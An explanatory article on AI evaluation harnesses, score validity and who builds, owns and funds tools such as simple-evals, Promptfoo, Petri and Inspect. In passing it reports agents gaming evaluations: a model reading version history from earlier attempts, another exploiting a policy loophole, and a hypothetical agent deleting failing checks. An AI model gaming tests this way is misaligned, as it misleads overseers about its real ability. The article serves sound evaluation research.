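# Who Builds AI Evaluation Software, and Why It Matters for the Validity of Scores

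## What an evaluation harness does

An evaluation harness is software that gives an AI model test questions or tasks, collects its output and turns that output into a score. When a company announces that its new language model got 80% on some test, a harness produced that score. Buyers use such scores to compare products, researchers use them to decide which methods work, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, but few of these people ever look at the harness.

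For a long time, researchers rewrote each test for their own use, or installed dozens of small libraries and debugged them one by one. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the research group EleutherAI built its Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021 to replace that work with one codebase that could run any test on any model. Many other harnesses now exist, including Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute publishes. Shared practices have developed more slowly than the software. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released draft guidance with a notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

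### Benchmark, harness and scaffold

A benchmark consists of a test's tasks, reference answers and scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and the model's answer must match the reference exactly. To get a score, someone has to write or install a harness, which is the software that sends the problems to a model and marks its answers. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how". Most harnesses include many benchmarks, and the same benchmark can run in many harnesses.

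Agents add another layer of software, called the agent scaffold. A language model on its own takes in text, outputs text and stops. To have it book a flight or repair a program, a developer wraps it in code that gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop so it can keep acting. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding products, are scaffolds with a model inside.

Many people also call the scaffold a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both an "evaluation harness", which runs tests from end to end, and an "agent harness (or scaffold)", which lets a model act. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) came about after one of its writers heard many conflicting explanations of the two words at a machine-learning conference. Its glossary uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool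 descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop, and it lists "eval harness" as a separate use. Governments use a different term. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, has "evaluation framework / software" in its glossary and includes agent scaffolding in what such software supplies.

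"Harness" can refer to software that marks a model's answers (an evaluation harness) or software that gives the model its tools (a scaffold), so a reader has to check what the software does. For example, "we improved the harness and the score rose ten points" could mean that the agent got better or that the marking changed.

### One multiple-choice question

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is a subset of GPQA, on which PhD-level experts in the relevant field score 65%, according to the *GPQA* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmarks that run in Inspect. Each question has four options and a key, which is the letter of the correct option.

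The harness first loads a question from a data file. Someone has already chosen which subset and version of the questions to use, and the order of the four answer options. The harness then inserts the question into a prompt template, a fixed text someone has written that tells the model, for instance, to think step by step and finish with a line giving the letter of its answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found no common wording across four popular implementations.

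The harness also sets sampling settings such as temperature. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely one. In Epoch AI's comparison, the default was 0 in EleutherAI's harness, 0.5 in OpenAI's general evaluation library, simple-evals, and 1.0 in the code OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models. OpenAI therefore shipped two defaults for the same test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary between runs at a temperature of 0, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

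The harness then calls the model, usually over the internet through a company that hosts it. The person running the test has already chosen the host, the maximum length of an answer, how much the model should reason first, and what happens when a request fails. In an experiment comparing hosts, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, so an overloaded server could lower a model's score. For its public results page, Epoch AI clears these errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases.

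The model returns a stretch of reasoning that should end with a letter, which a search pattern extracts. Someone had to write that pattern, and someone had to decide what to do with a reply in which it finds nothing. The scorer, the part of the harness that decides whether an output counts as correct, then only has to compare the letter with the answer key and record a match or a mismatch.

Last, the harness averages. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the average as an error rate:

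R̂(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer key and |D| is the number of questions. For a multiple-choice test, ℓ is 0 if the model's answer matches the key and 1 if it doesn't, so accuracy is 1 − R̂. With 198 questions, each one moves the score by about half a percentage point.

Even the averaging involves a choice, because evaluators often give a model the same item several times. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds on three attempts out of four. The probability that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%. The probability that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. People publish both kinds of figure, and readers can tell little about the system from a score unless they know which kind it is.

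GPQA came with its own evaluation code. According to Epoch AI, practitioners no longer use that code and typically rewrite the test inside a larger harness, so whoever rewrites the test makes most of the choices described above.

Multiple choice is popular because it is easy to score. Free text is harder because a model can express one correct idea in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Restricting the answer to four letters avoids it. When a benchmark needs free text, the harness often uses a second language model, called a judge model, as the scorer, and somebody has to choose that model and write its marking instructions.

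### One agent task

According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, an evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of items, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer. The solver can be a single call to the model or a full agent that uses tools over many turns. Replacing a single call with an agent makes the solver far larger but leaves the dataset and scorer roughly unchanged.

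Suppose the task is to book a flight for a customer. The harness sets up an environment, such as a mock airline with a database of flights and reservations. Someone decides what the database contains and how much computing power the agent gets. Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment, but this is easy to get wrong. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

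The scaffold gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, such as one that searches for flights and one that makes a reservation. In some benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can change the score considerably.

The scaffold then starts a loop. It sends the model a record of everything that has happened so far, and the model returns either a message to the customer or a structured request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. As the record grows, the scaffold's design determines which parts of it the model still sees.

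The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns, time or text. Someone has to choose that limit. For example, a sample configuration from Anthropic for a customer-support task allows ten turns, so an agent that would have resolved the case on the eleventh fails.

Finally, the scorer checks the state of the environment. In a flight-booking task, it checks whether the reservation exists in the database rather than relying on the agent's last message. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the route it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. That advice does not resolve every case. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in the benchmark τ2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result. This was a failure under the written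 rule, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model at a service desk might see it as good news or as a warning.

Evaluators also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means working on the instructions, tools and settings so that the model shows its full ability. Epoch AI describes two designs. A locked-scaffold comparison compares models by running them all inside the same scaffold. The other design tests how much the best systems can do by running each in a leading product such as Claude Code. Rankings should not mix scores from the two designs, but the scores alone don't show which design was used.

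### What makes a score valid

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people base on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view from educational testing that validity is a property of the inference, not the test. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where a measurement M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yields an inference I. A 75% on GPQA-Diamond might well support "this model would get about 75% on more questions of the same sort" but give very little support to "this model can do a chemist's job", because the second claim needs many more assumptions.

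Even for the modest claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together suffice: the questions are independent of the model (for instance, its developer did not train it on them), they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. All three concern the data, but the formula for R̂ also assumes that the program computes ℓ. If the search pattern misses a letter because the model set it in bold type, the harness averages something other than ℓ, and choosing the questions more carefully will not fix that.

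A good benchmark can yield an invalid score if the harness that runs it is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues treat the validity of a benchmark and the reliability of the software as separate engineering problems, and success at one does not help with the other. A harness can also run without error on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Biderman and colleagues designed their harness to give consistent measurements whether or not the benchmark is valid, and they leave the choice of benchmark to the user.

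Scoring bugs and a restrictive scaffold can greatly lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because Anthropic made both changes together, nobody can tell from these two scores how much each contributed to the 53-point gain, but the original 42% badly understated the model's ability.

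### The oracle problem

A harness with a broken scorer still runs to the end and prints a plausible number, so the fault is harder to notice than most software faults, which cause a visible failure such as a crash or a blank page.

Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The problem is the challenge of finding one. The paper compares any real oracle D with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict and which nobody can know "in all but the most trivial cases". An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is truly correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is truly correct, G(a) ⇒ D(a). In general, no real oracle is both sound and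 complete.

In an AI evaluation, the model is the system under test and the scorer is the oracle. The CORE-Bench scorer that rejected "96.12" was incomplete. A scorer that passes an agent for deleting the failing checks instead of fixing the program is unsound. Incompleteness makes a model look weaker than it is, and unsoundness makes it look stronger. A single scorer can have both flaws, in which case the errors partly cancel and the total looks even more normal.

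The scorer is the only component of the harness that judges whether an answer is correct, so nothing else in the harness can detect the scorer's mistakes. An answer key does not solve this problem, even for multiple-choice questions. The key contains the correct letter, but the model writes paragraphs, and the code that extracts a letter from them may get it wrong.

The total score does little to reveal such an error either. Suppose a model answers 158 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, which is 79.8%, but the search pattern fails to find the letter in ten of the correct answers. The harness reports 148, or 74.7%. The missing five points would look like ordinary noise. Epoch AI got averages from 74% to 80% for one gpt-oss model when it varied the prompt and temperature, and it saw variation of that size even when it repeated the test with the same implementation. Zhao and colleagues,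 who studied 57 harnesses, point out that infrastructure faults can appear as small shifts in a score, where conventional test software would report an explicit failure.

A person who reads the reply can see at once that the model chose C and the harness recorded nothing. But the number of replies makes it hard to check every one. Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the scores, which produces 1,584 to 6,336 replies for one model on one small benchmark. Reading a sample is feasible, and Anthropic's stated rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the model did.

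### The roles behind a score

Seven roles are involved in producing and using an evaluation score, and one organisation may hold several of them. A task writer produces the tasks and the answer key. A developer builds the harness, and an owner controls which changes go into it. A funder pays for the people or the computing time. An operator chooses the settings and runs the test. A publisher decides which results to release and how to describe them, and a seller stands to gain or lose from the score.

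GPQA shows how these roles can overlap. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. The version in Inspect Evals builds on the one in OpenAI's simple-evals, so anyone who uses it to test an OpenAI model is scoring that model with code derived from OpenAI's own. This is a reason to check the code, but it isn't evidence of bias. Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs.

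The organizations that build evaluation software may also differ from the one that owns it. The UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute all contributed to Inspect Evals, but a London nonprofit maintains it. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the project now accepts code only from contributors approved in advance. Funders may have a stake in the results too. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model hosts, paid for the credits Epoch AI used on its platform to compare hosts. Epoch AI disclosed this, said it had kept full editorial control, and reported several errors on requests sent through OpenRouter.

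The pairing of operator and seller deserves the most attention because the operator can set or override most of the choices described above, from the temperature to the turn limit.

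## Finding out who built, owned and paid for the harness

A reader can look for that overlap by listing the seven roles behind a score, naming who fills each one, and marking those filled by the company that sells the model. Until someone else checks the work done in the marked roles, the reader is taking the seller's word for it, so those are the roles to check first. A seller that fills five of the seven hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

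Developers and owners are easy to identify when the software is public. Most of it is on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the account name in a repository's address normally belongs to the owner. The repository address on the website for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) harness, contains the account name "UKGovernmentBEIS", after a British ministry that the government broke up in 2023. A licence file sets out what other people may do with the code, and the package listing from which users install it gives an author.

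Funders are harder to find. Acknowledgements, grant applications and investment announcements sometimes name them. The best places to find the operator and the settings are the footnotes under a results table and the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model. In the cases below, the funder's name is the one most often missing. The settings are also often missing when one company reports a score for another company's model.

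### simple-evals, built by OpenAI

OpenAI wrote *simple-evals*, a small harness, to score its own models, then released it "so we can be transparent about the accuracy numbers we're publishing". OpenAI partly delivers on this. In footnotes to its results table, it discloses that o3 and o4-mini had no tools, that newer models were tested on a different version of the MATH benchmark, and that it had adjusted the pattern that finds the model's answer in GPQA. Some of the published scores are unflattering, such as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o's 46.0 on GPQA, down from 53.1 for the August version.

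The table also lists ten models from Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google, under the heading "Other Models (Reported)". It gives the prompt setting for all ten as "unknown", and OpenAI warns in the same notes that scores are sensitive to prompting. So the table can't establish that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 59.4, beat every listed version of GPT-4o on GPQA, even though this comparison favours a rival. Anthropic probably ran the evaluation that produced Claude's score, and OpenAI, a competitor, published it in this table.

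OpenAI also chose how to ask the questions. It uses a short, plain instruction with no worked examples, and argues that this is closer to how people use the models. That is plausible, and longer prompts with examples do come from a time when models followed instructions less well, but the choice is still a seller's judgement about how to test its own product.

In July 2025, OpenAI stopped adding new models and results to its simple-evals repository. It kept the repository online as the reference version of the HealthBench, BrowseComp and SimpleQA benchmarks. OpenAI says it is not actively monitoring bug reports or proposed changes, though it might accept bug fixes. A reader who wants to know how OpenAI produced a more recent score usually has to look in a system card.

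### Promptfoo, bought by OpenAI

Ian Webster wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading a language-model team at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He and Michael D'Angelo then founded a company, which raised about $23.4 million in rounds led by the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Insight Partners. The software runs a developer's tests on an AI application and grades the replies. It also attacks the application automatically to find security holes. More than 350,000 developers had used it by March 2026, and its GitHub description lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

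On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. A week later, Promptfoo confirmed on GitHub that it had joined OpenAI. OpenAI's reason was commercial. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, because businesses that deploy agents need to test them and keep records of the tests. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, wrote that the move would give them more resources and access to research on the models themselves, and let them help teams catch vulnerabilities earlier.

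The assurances about the software's future came from different places:

| Assurance | Who gave it, and where |
|---|---|
| Work on the open-source project will continue | OpenAI, in its announcement |
| The current licence will stay | OpenAI, in a post on X that The Next Web reported |
| The tool will keep supporting many companies' models | Webster and D'Angelo, in their own post |

For anyone comparing vendors, the most important assurance is the one about supporting many companies' models. It comes from two founders who were about to join OpenAI, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include it. None of the assurances has an end date or an outside body to enforce it. So far the licence hasn't changed. Cankurt's *Promptfoo*, a product review updated on 6 November 2026, still lists a free core under the permissive MIT licence, support for models from Anthropic and Google, and a paid tier for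 enterprises.

TinyFish, a company that publishes a newsletter on AI agents, doubted that such assurances would be enough. It argued that developers had adopted Promptfoo "because it belonged to nobody", and pointed out that OpenAI had announced no governance barrier between the open-source project and its own commercial platform. In another issue, TinyFish compared the situation to credit rating agencies before 2008, when debt issuers paid for the ratings and the ratings became inflated. It claimed that commercial incentives can gradually change what gets scrutinised without anyone acting in bad faith.

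The comparison with rating agencies only partly fits. An issuer wanted a high rating to show to investors. Most people who run Promptfoo are testing their own application and want to find weaknesses before an attacker does, so a lenient tool doesn't help them. The analogy is much closer when a company shows its Promptfoo results to a customer, an auditor or a regulator. In February 2026, a security team that had tested its OpenAI-based product could tell an auditor that it had used a tool independent of OpenAI. By April it could no longer say so, even if the code and the findings were identical. The loss of independence is real, but nobody has shown that the results got worse.

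### Petri, given away by Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing how models behave. An auditor model reads a short description of a scenario and plays a user in a long conversation with the target model. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try again. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on traits such as flattery or dangerous conduct.

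Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the early assessments, Anthropic was the developer, owner, operator, publisher and seller. It also used Petri on other companies' models, and its *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) included results for recent frontier models. According to Anthropic, AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to build evaluations for its own testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The operator in that case was a government, but it was testing Anthropic's model with software that Anthropic had written.

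In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, which it describes as an AI evaluation nonprofit. It wanted to keep the tool "independent of any AI lab" so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Anthropic has an interest in this, since a good score for Claude is worth more from a neutral tool. But rivals and governments also benefit, and giving up control of the tool is a bigger sacrifice than promising to use it fairly.

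The transfer changed who owns Petri and who develops future versions, but not who runs it for Claude's system cards. Much of the content probably still dates from Anthropic's time. Anthropic added 70 scenarios in January 2026, and the full set now has just over 170. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, describes the tool as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team, based on work by Anthropic's alignment team. Its sample commands use one Claude model as the auditor, another as the judge, and an OpenAI model as the target. Users choose the model for each role, but a newcomer who copies the sample commands will have Anthropic's models questioning and grading a competitor's.

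Meridian Labs' funding and governance are harder to trace. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* identifies JJ Allaire as the creator of Inspect and a founder at Meridian Labs, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Meridian's documentation for Petri names Meridian's funders or board. The funder's row for Petri stays blank for that reason. There is no sign that an AI company pays Meridian, but "independent of any AI lab" is a claim about money and control, and Anthropic gave no details about either. Anthropic likened the move to giving the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The Linux Foundation publishes lists of its corporate members and directors, so outsiders can see who might influence it. Similar lists from Meridian would settle most of the question, especially with a note on who may change the judge's instructions.

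### Inspect, started by a government

AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Allaire said it was meant to give governments, researchers and AI companies a shared technical foundation for testing advanced models. More than 240 people have contributed code. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

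Inspect's ownership is less simple than the government's account name suggests. Anthropic's announcement lists Inspect among the tools that Petri joins at Meridian Labs, yet the package record for UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, still names AISI as the author. Meridian is the author of add-ons such as Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), released in November, which supplies coding agents for use in Inspect. PyPI, the public index for installing Python software, lists packages from both organisations under Allaire's account. In *Announcing Inspect Evals* (2024), Allaire wrote as a member of AISI's technical staff. So the government owns Inspect, and Inspect's creator now helps lead a nonprofit that builds on it. That may be good for continuity, but it also means that a role table for a score from Inspect should mention Meridian.

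A government doesn't sell language models, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it can still run short of money. Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, has managed the benchmark collection Inspect Evals under contract to AISI since January 2025. In an appeal for donations that autumn, it said it had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, but budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax left it with enough for 1.2. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and code submissions on schedule, and it expected to have fewer than 45.

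Users were already noticing problems. Staff at AISI and its US counterpart told Arcadia that they didn't fully trust the implementations and ran their own checks, which duplicated work. Some faults, such as badly configured tools, were silent. Arcadia asked for $50,000 and got it from donors on the funding site Manifund. No seller is involved here, but an unfixed bug in a benchmark makes its scores wrong whoever owns it.

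According to the appeal, one of the engineers, who planned to work four to eight hours a week on Inspect Evals, was also contracting with Anthropic. That connection is worth noting but not pursuing further, because several people review the code in public and a part-time contractor has far less influence over a score than the person who chooses the settings.

### EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness

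The community-built alternative is EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online. Model developers are involved in this harness too. EleutherAI trains language models, which it gives away, and when it set up a nonprofit institute in 2023, its donors included Stability AI, a company that develops and sells generative models. These interests are much weaker than OpenAI's interest in a score for an OpenAI product. Still, "community-built" only describes who wrote the code, so a reader has to check separately who paid for it.

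### What an open licence fixes

All of these harnesses are open source, and their owners often cite this as a reason to trust them. The MIT licence, which covers Promptfoo, Inspect and OpenAI's evaluation code, allows anyone to read, run, copy and change the software. Someone who doubts a score can read the scoring code without asking its owner. Even if OpenAI put future versions of Promptfoo under a restrictive licence, people could keep using and developing the copies they already had.

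Programmers call such a separate continuation a fork. Reusing code protects users in a similar way. OpenAI has largely stopped maintaining simple-evals, but the maintainers of Inspect Evals, who took their GPQA code from it, can fix a bug in that code themselves.

Copying the code is free, but maintaining it is expensive. TinyFish makes this point about Promptfoo, whose 248 contributors and large corporate users wouldn't automatically follow a fork. Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI bought it. Even a smaller project costs about £90,000 for three months, according to Arcadia's figures for maintaining the roughly 90 benchmarks it then had with three full-time staff, and few people who distrust a score can afford £30,000 a month for an alternative.

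An open licence also leaves the owner in charge of the defaults. Promptfoo can use a judge model to mark free-text replies. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, the software picks the judge by which company's access key it finds: gpt-5 for an OpenAI key, claude-sonnet-5 for an Anthropic key and gemini-2.5-pro for a Google key. Someone comparing several companies' models will have several keys. Promptfoo lists gpt-5 as the general default, so an OpenAI model then probably marks every company's replies, including OpenAI's own.

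Promptfoo documents how users can change the judge with a single option. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have imposed the default, since TinyFish was already complaining about a GPT-5 grader when the sale was announced. But as the owner, OpenAI now decides whether to keep that default, which bugs to fix first and how soon a competitor's new model will work properly. Anyone can see these decisions in the public code, but most users run whatever they installed without checking the code.

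The licence does not affect who runs the test or which settings they choose. Even when the code is open, others can repeat a test only if the operator also publishes the settings.

### When a seller goes to an outsider

A seller can also pay or ask someone else to do the measuring. The operator's or task writer's row then lists another name, and sometimes the arrangement adds real independence. The terms of the arrangement matter more than the name, and they can take a long time to become public.

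Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it. No earlier model had passed 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the FrontierMath paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, except a set that Epoch AI was holding back. It said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and it had been wrong not to push for more openness. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

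OpenAI had an ordinary reason to pay because it needed harder tests, and clients normally own the work they commission. Its access to the solutions doesn't show that it trained on them. But a careful reader of the original paper would have left the funder's row blank and could not have known that the model's seller could see the answers. The problems that Epoch AI held back are the most useful safeguard, because a model that had memorised the others would do noticeably worse on them.

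An outside evaluator can also acquire a conflict of interest after it starts publishing scores. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs leaderboards that rank models from many companies. In June 2025, Meta, which develops its own models, invested about $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Scale said that it would remain independent. Even if Scale changed nothing about its tests, anyone citing one of its later rankings should list Meta as a part owner. This matters most when the ranking includes Meta's models.

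Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent that runs on models from Anthropic and others as well as on Cognition's own. In October 2025, The Information reported, citing Cognition's president, Russell Kaplan, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had asked Cognition to test their models before release on its private benchmark, Junior Dev. The benchmark consists of long programming tasks in existing codebases, and Cognition gives the labs a score along with comments on each model's weaknesses. Kaplan said Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was then in first place.

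Cognition is thus a customer of at least one company whose models it tests. It also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, since all three sell coding agents. The labs still have good reasons to use its tests. Public benchmarks leak into training data, and models can then memorise the answers, whereas Cognition keeps its tasks private. Cognition also has practical experience of what makes a coding agent useful, and it found that designing Devin to do well on SWE-bench, a popular public benchmark, did not make it better at real tasks. As a customer, it wants to know which model is best. But because the tests are private, outsiders can't read the tasks or the scoring code. The report gives no terms, so the funder's row is blank here too. Junior Dev may well be an excellent guide for the labs' own engineers, who can compare its results with their other tests, but an outsider should give its rankings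 much less weight than a score whose code is public.

Some evaluators try to avoid sellers' money but still have ties to sellers. According to the newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR deliberately spread its funding across several foundations, but it can test unreleased models only if the companies allow it. The essay also reports that SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its funding from Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, though SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating more than once, and the essay describes the evaluations as rigorous. Such a connection belongs in the funder's row as a note, but it is a much weaker reason for doubt than a seller running the test itself.

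### A role table for one score

OpenAI lists a GPQA score of 82.8 for o3 in the simple-evals results. According to the footnotes, the model had no tools or system prompt and used the default reasoning level. The results table omits the GPQA subset and the number of runs.

| Role | Who | Where a reader finds it | The seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task writer | Experts in biology, physics and chemistry | GPQA's own documentation | No |
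| Developer | OpenAI | Introductory notes to simple-evals | Yes |
| Owner | OpenAI | Repository account | Yes |
| Funder | Presumably OpenAI | No funding note | Presumably |
| Operator | OpenAI | Introductory notes, which present the scores as OpenAI's own | Yes |
| Publisher | OpenAI | Results table | Yes |
| Seller | OpenAI | OpenAI sells access to o3 | Yes |

OpenAI appears in every row except the task writer's, so the most useful check would be for someone else to run o3 on the same questions with code that isn't derived from OpenAI's. That rules out the GPQA test in Inspect Evals.

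## How a seller's interest can shift a score without fraud

A company that fills six of the seven roles, as OpenAI probably does for its o3 score, can get an inflated score without faking anything. Running a test takes dozens of small decisions, most with several defensible answers. If the people making those decisions can see the score and would like it to be higher, the mistakes they leave uncorrected will tend to be ones that raise it, and they may never notice this.

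### Defaults that suit the seller's model

A developer usually tries a new harness on its own model first and keeps the settings that worked. Suppose a company trains its models to finish with "Answer: C", and its harness accepts only that form. The harness applies the same rule to every model, but a rival's model that chooses the right answer and words it differently gets no credit. Epoch AI, which has no model to sell, requires this form on GPQA-Diamond, and Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs because of poor formatting, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

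Sellers sometimes adjust settings for other companies' models. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's simple-evals gives Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a long system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the question). OpenAI's own reasoning models get no system prompt. The long prompt may help or hurt Claude, and someone would have to run the test with and without it to find out.

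The sign to look for in published results is a score that drops sharply when an outsider runs the same model with a different setup. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and got much lower numbers than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the benchmark, but also says that its changes to the setup "could perhaps be justified". A seller with a good reason for changing the setup won't feel that it is cheating, but its score still can't go on the same leaderboard as scores from other setups.

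### Uneven debugging

In a hypothetical case, two models both deserve a score of 70. The code that connects each model to the harness has a bug that is equally likely to add or subtract 4 points, independently for each model. If nobody looks for bugs, each model scores either 74 or 66, which averages to 70.

Now the seller looks at its own model's result. At 66 it suspects a fault, finds the bug and gets the correct 70. At 74 it is pleased and moves on. Nobody at the company examines the rival's result at all. The averages become:

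Seller's model: (74 + 70) / 2 = 72

Rival's model: (74 + 66) / 2 = 70

The seller's model now finishes ahead half the time and behind only a quarter of the time, although the two are equally good.

The repairs in this example were all correct, so an auditor who reviewed them would find nothing wrong. The bias comes from the bugs that nobody looked for. If the seller checked the rival's low scores just as carefully, the comparison would be fair, but both models would average 72. To get 70 for both, the seller would have to check scores of 74 as carefully as scores of 66.

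Some bugs can only lower a score, such as a search pattern that misses correct answers. In another invented example, two models should both score 70, but a bug of this kind removes 4 points half the time. The seller fixes the bug when it affects its own model, which scores 70, but not when it affects the rival, which averages 68. An outsider who checked the seller's own score would find it correct, but the comparison would still be off by 2 points on average.

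Anthropic's repairs to CORE-Bench show that a seller can find real faults behind a low score for its own model. The argument also requires that sellers neglect their rivals' low scores, which the repairs don't show. Evidence of such neglect might include a seller's table that gives a competitor's model a lower score than the competitor or an independent evaluator gets for it, or a project history in which bug fixes cluster after bad results for one company's models.

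### Publishing the best of many variants

Shortly before a release, a developer often has several candidate versions of a model. If it tests them all and publishes the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even if the candidates are equally good, because it was probably due partly to luck.

Suppose N variants all have the true score μ, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the best score is then

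E[best] = μ + c·σ, where c = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The multiplier c is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so most of the gain comes from the first few variants. On a test where σ is 3 points, a developer with ten equal variants would publish a score about 4.6 points too high on average, and one with 27 would publish a score about 6 points too high.

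If all the variants answer the same questions, their errors are partly correlated, so choosing the best one raises the score less. If some variants really are better, the best score rises more, but part of that rise reflects real improvement.

The variants can also be prompts or temperatures for a single model. Epoch AI found a six-point spread this way for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, but judged it too small to be statistically significant. A seller that tried every setting and published the highest average would be reporting a real result, but a repeat would probably score lower. A reader can suspect this when a seller gives one score without saying how many attempts it made.

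### Tuning the software on the test items

A developer can also select one step at a time, by reading the tasks a model failed, rewriting the prompt or a tool, rerunning the same tasks and keeping the change if the score rises. Some of these changes would help on any task, but others help only on the tasks being rerun, and the developer can't distinguish them from the score alone. Epoch AI warns that customising the software for each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation" in this way.

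Good elicitation also requires tuning, so a ban would make many models look weaker than they are. The standard remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and report the score on another. If a benchmark has tasks that the developer never saw, a much lower score on them is the clearest sign that tuning has inflated the main score. If the seller publishes its prompts, instructions that make sense only for one benchmark's tasks are another sign.

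### Leaving out failed runs

Some attempts fail because of infrastructure problems, and an evaluator has to decide whether they count. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of such problems. A model that solved 334 of those 477 tasks would score 70%. Over all 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed the 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them. That 4.6-point range is enough to reorder closely matched models.

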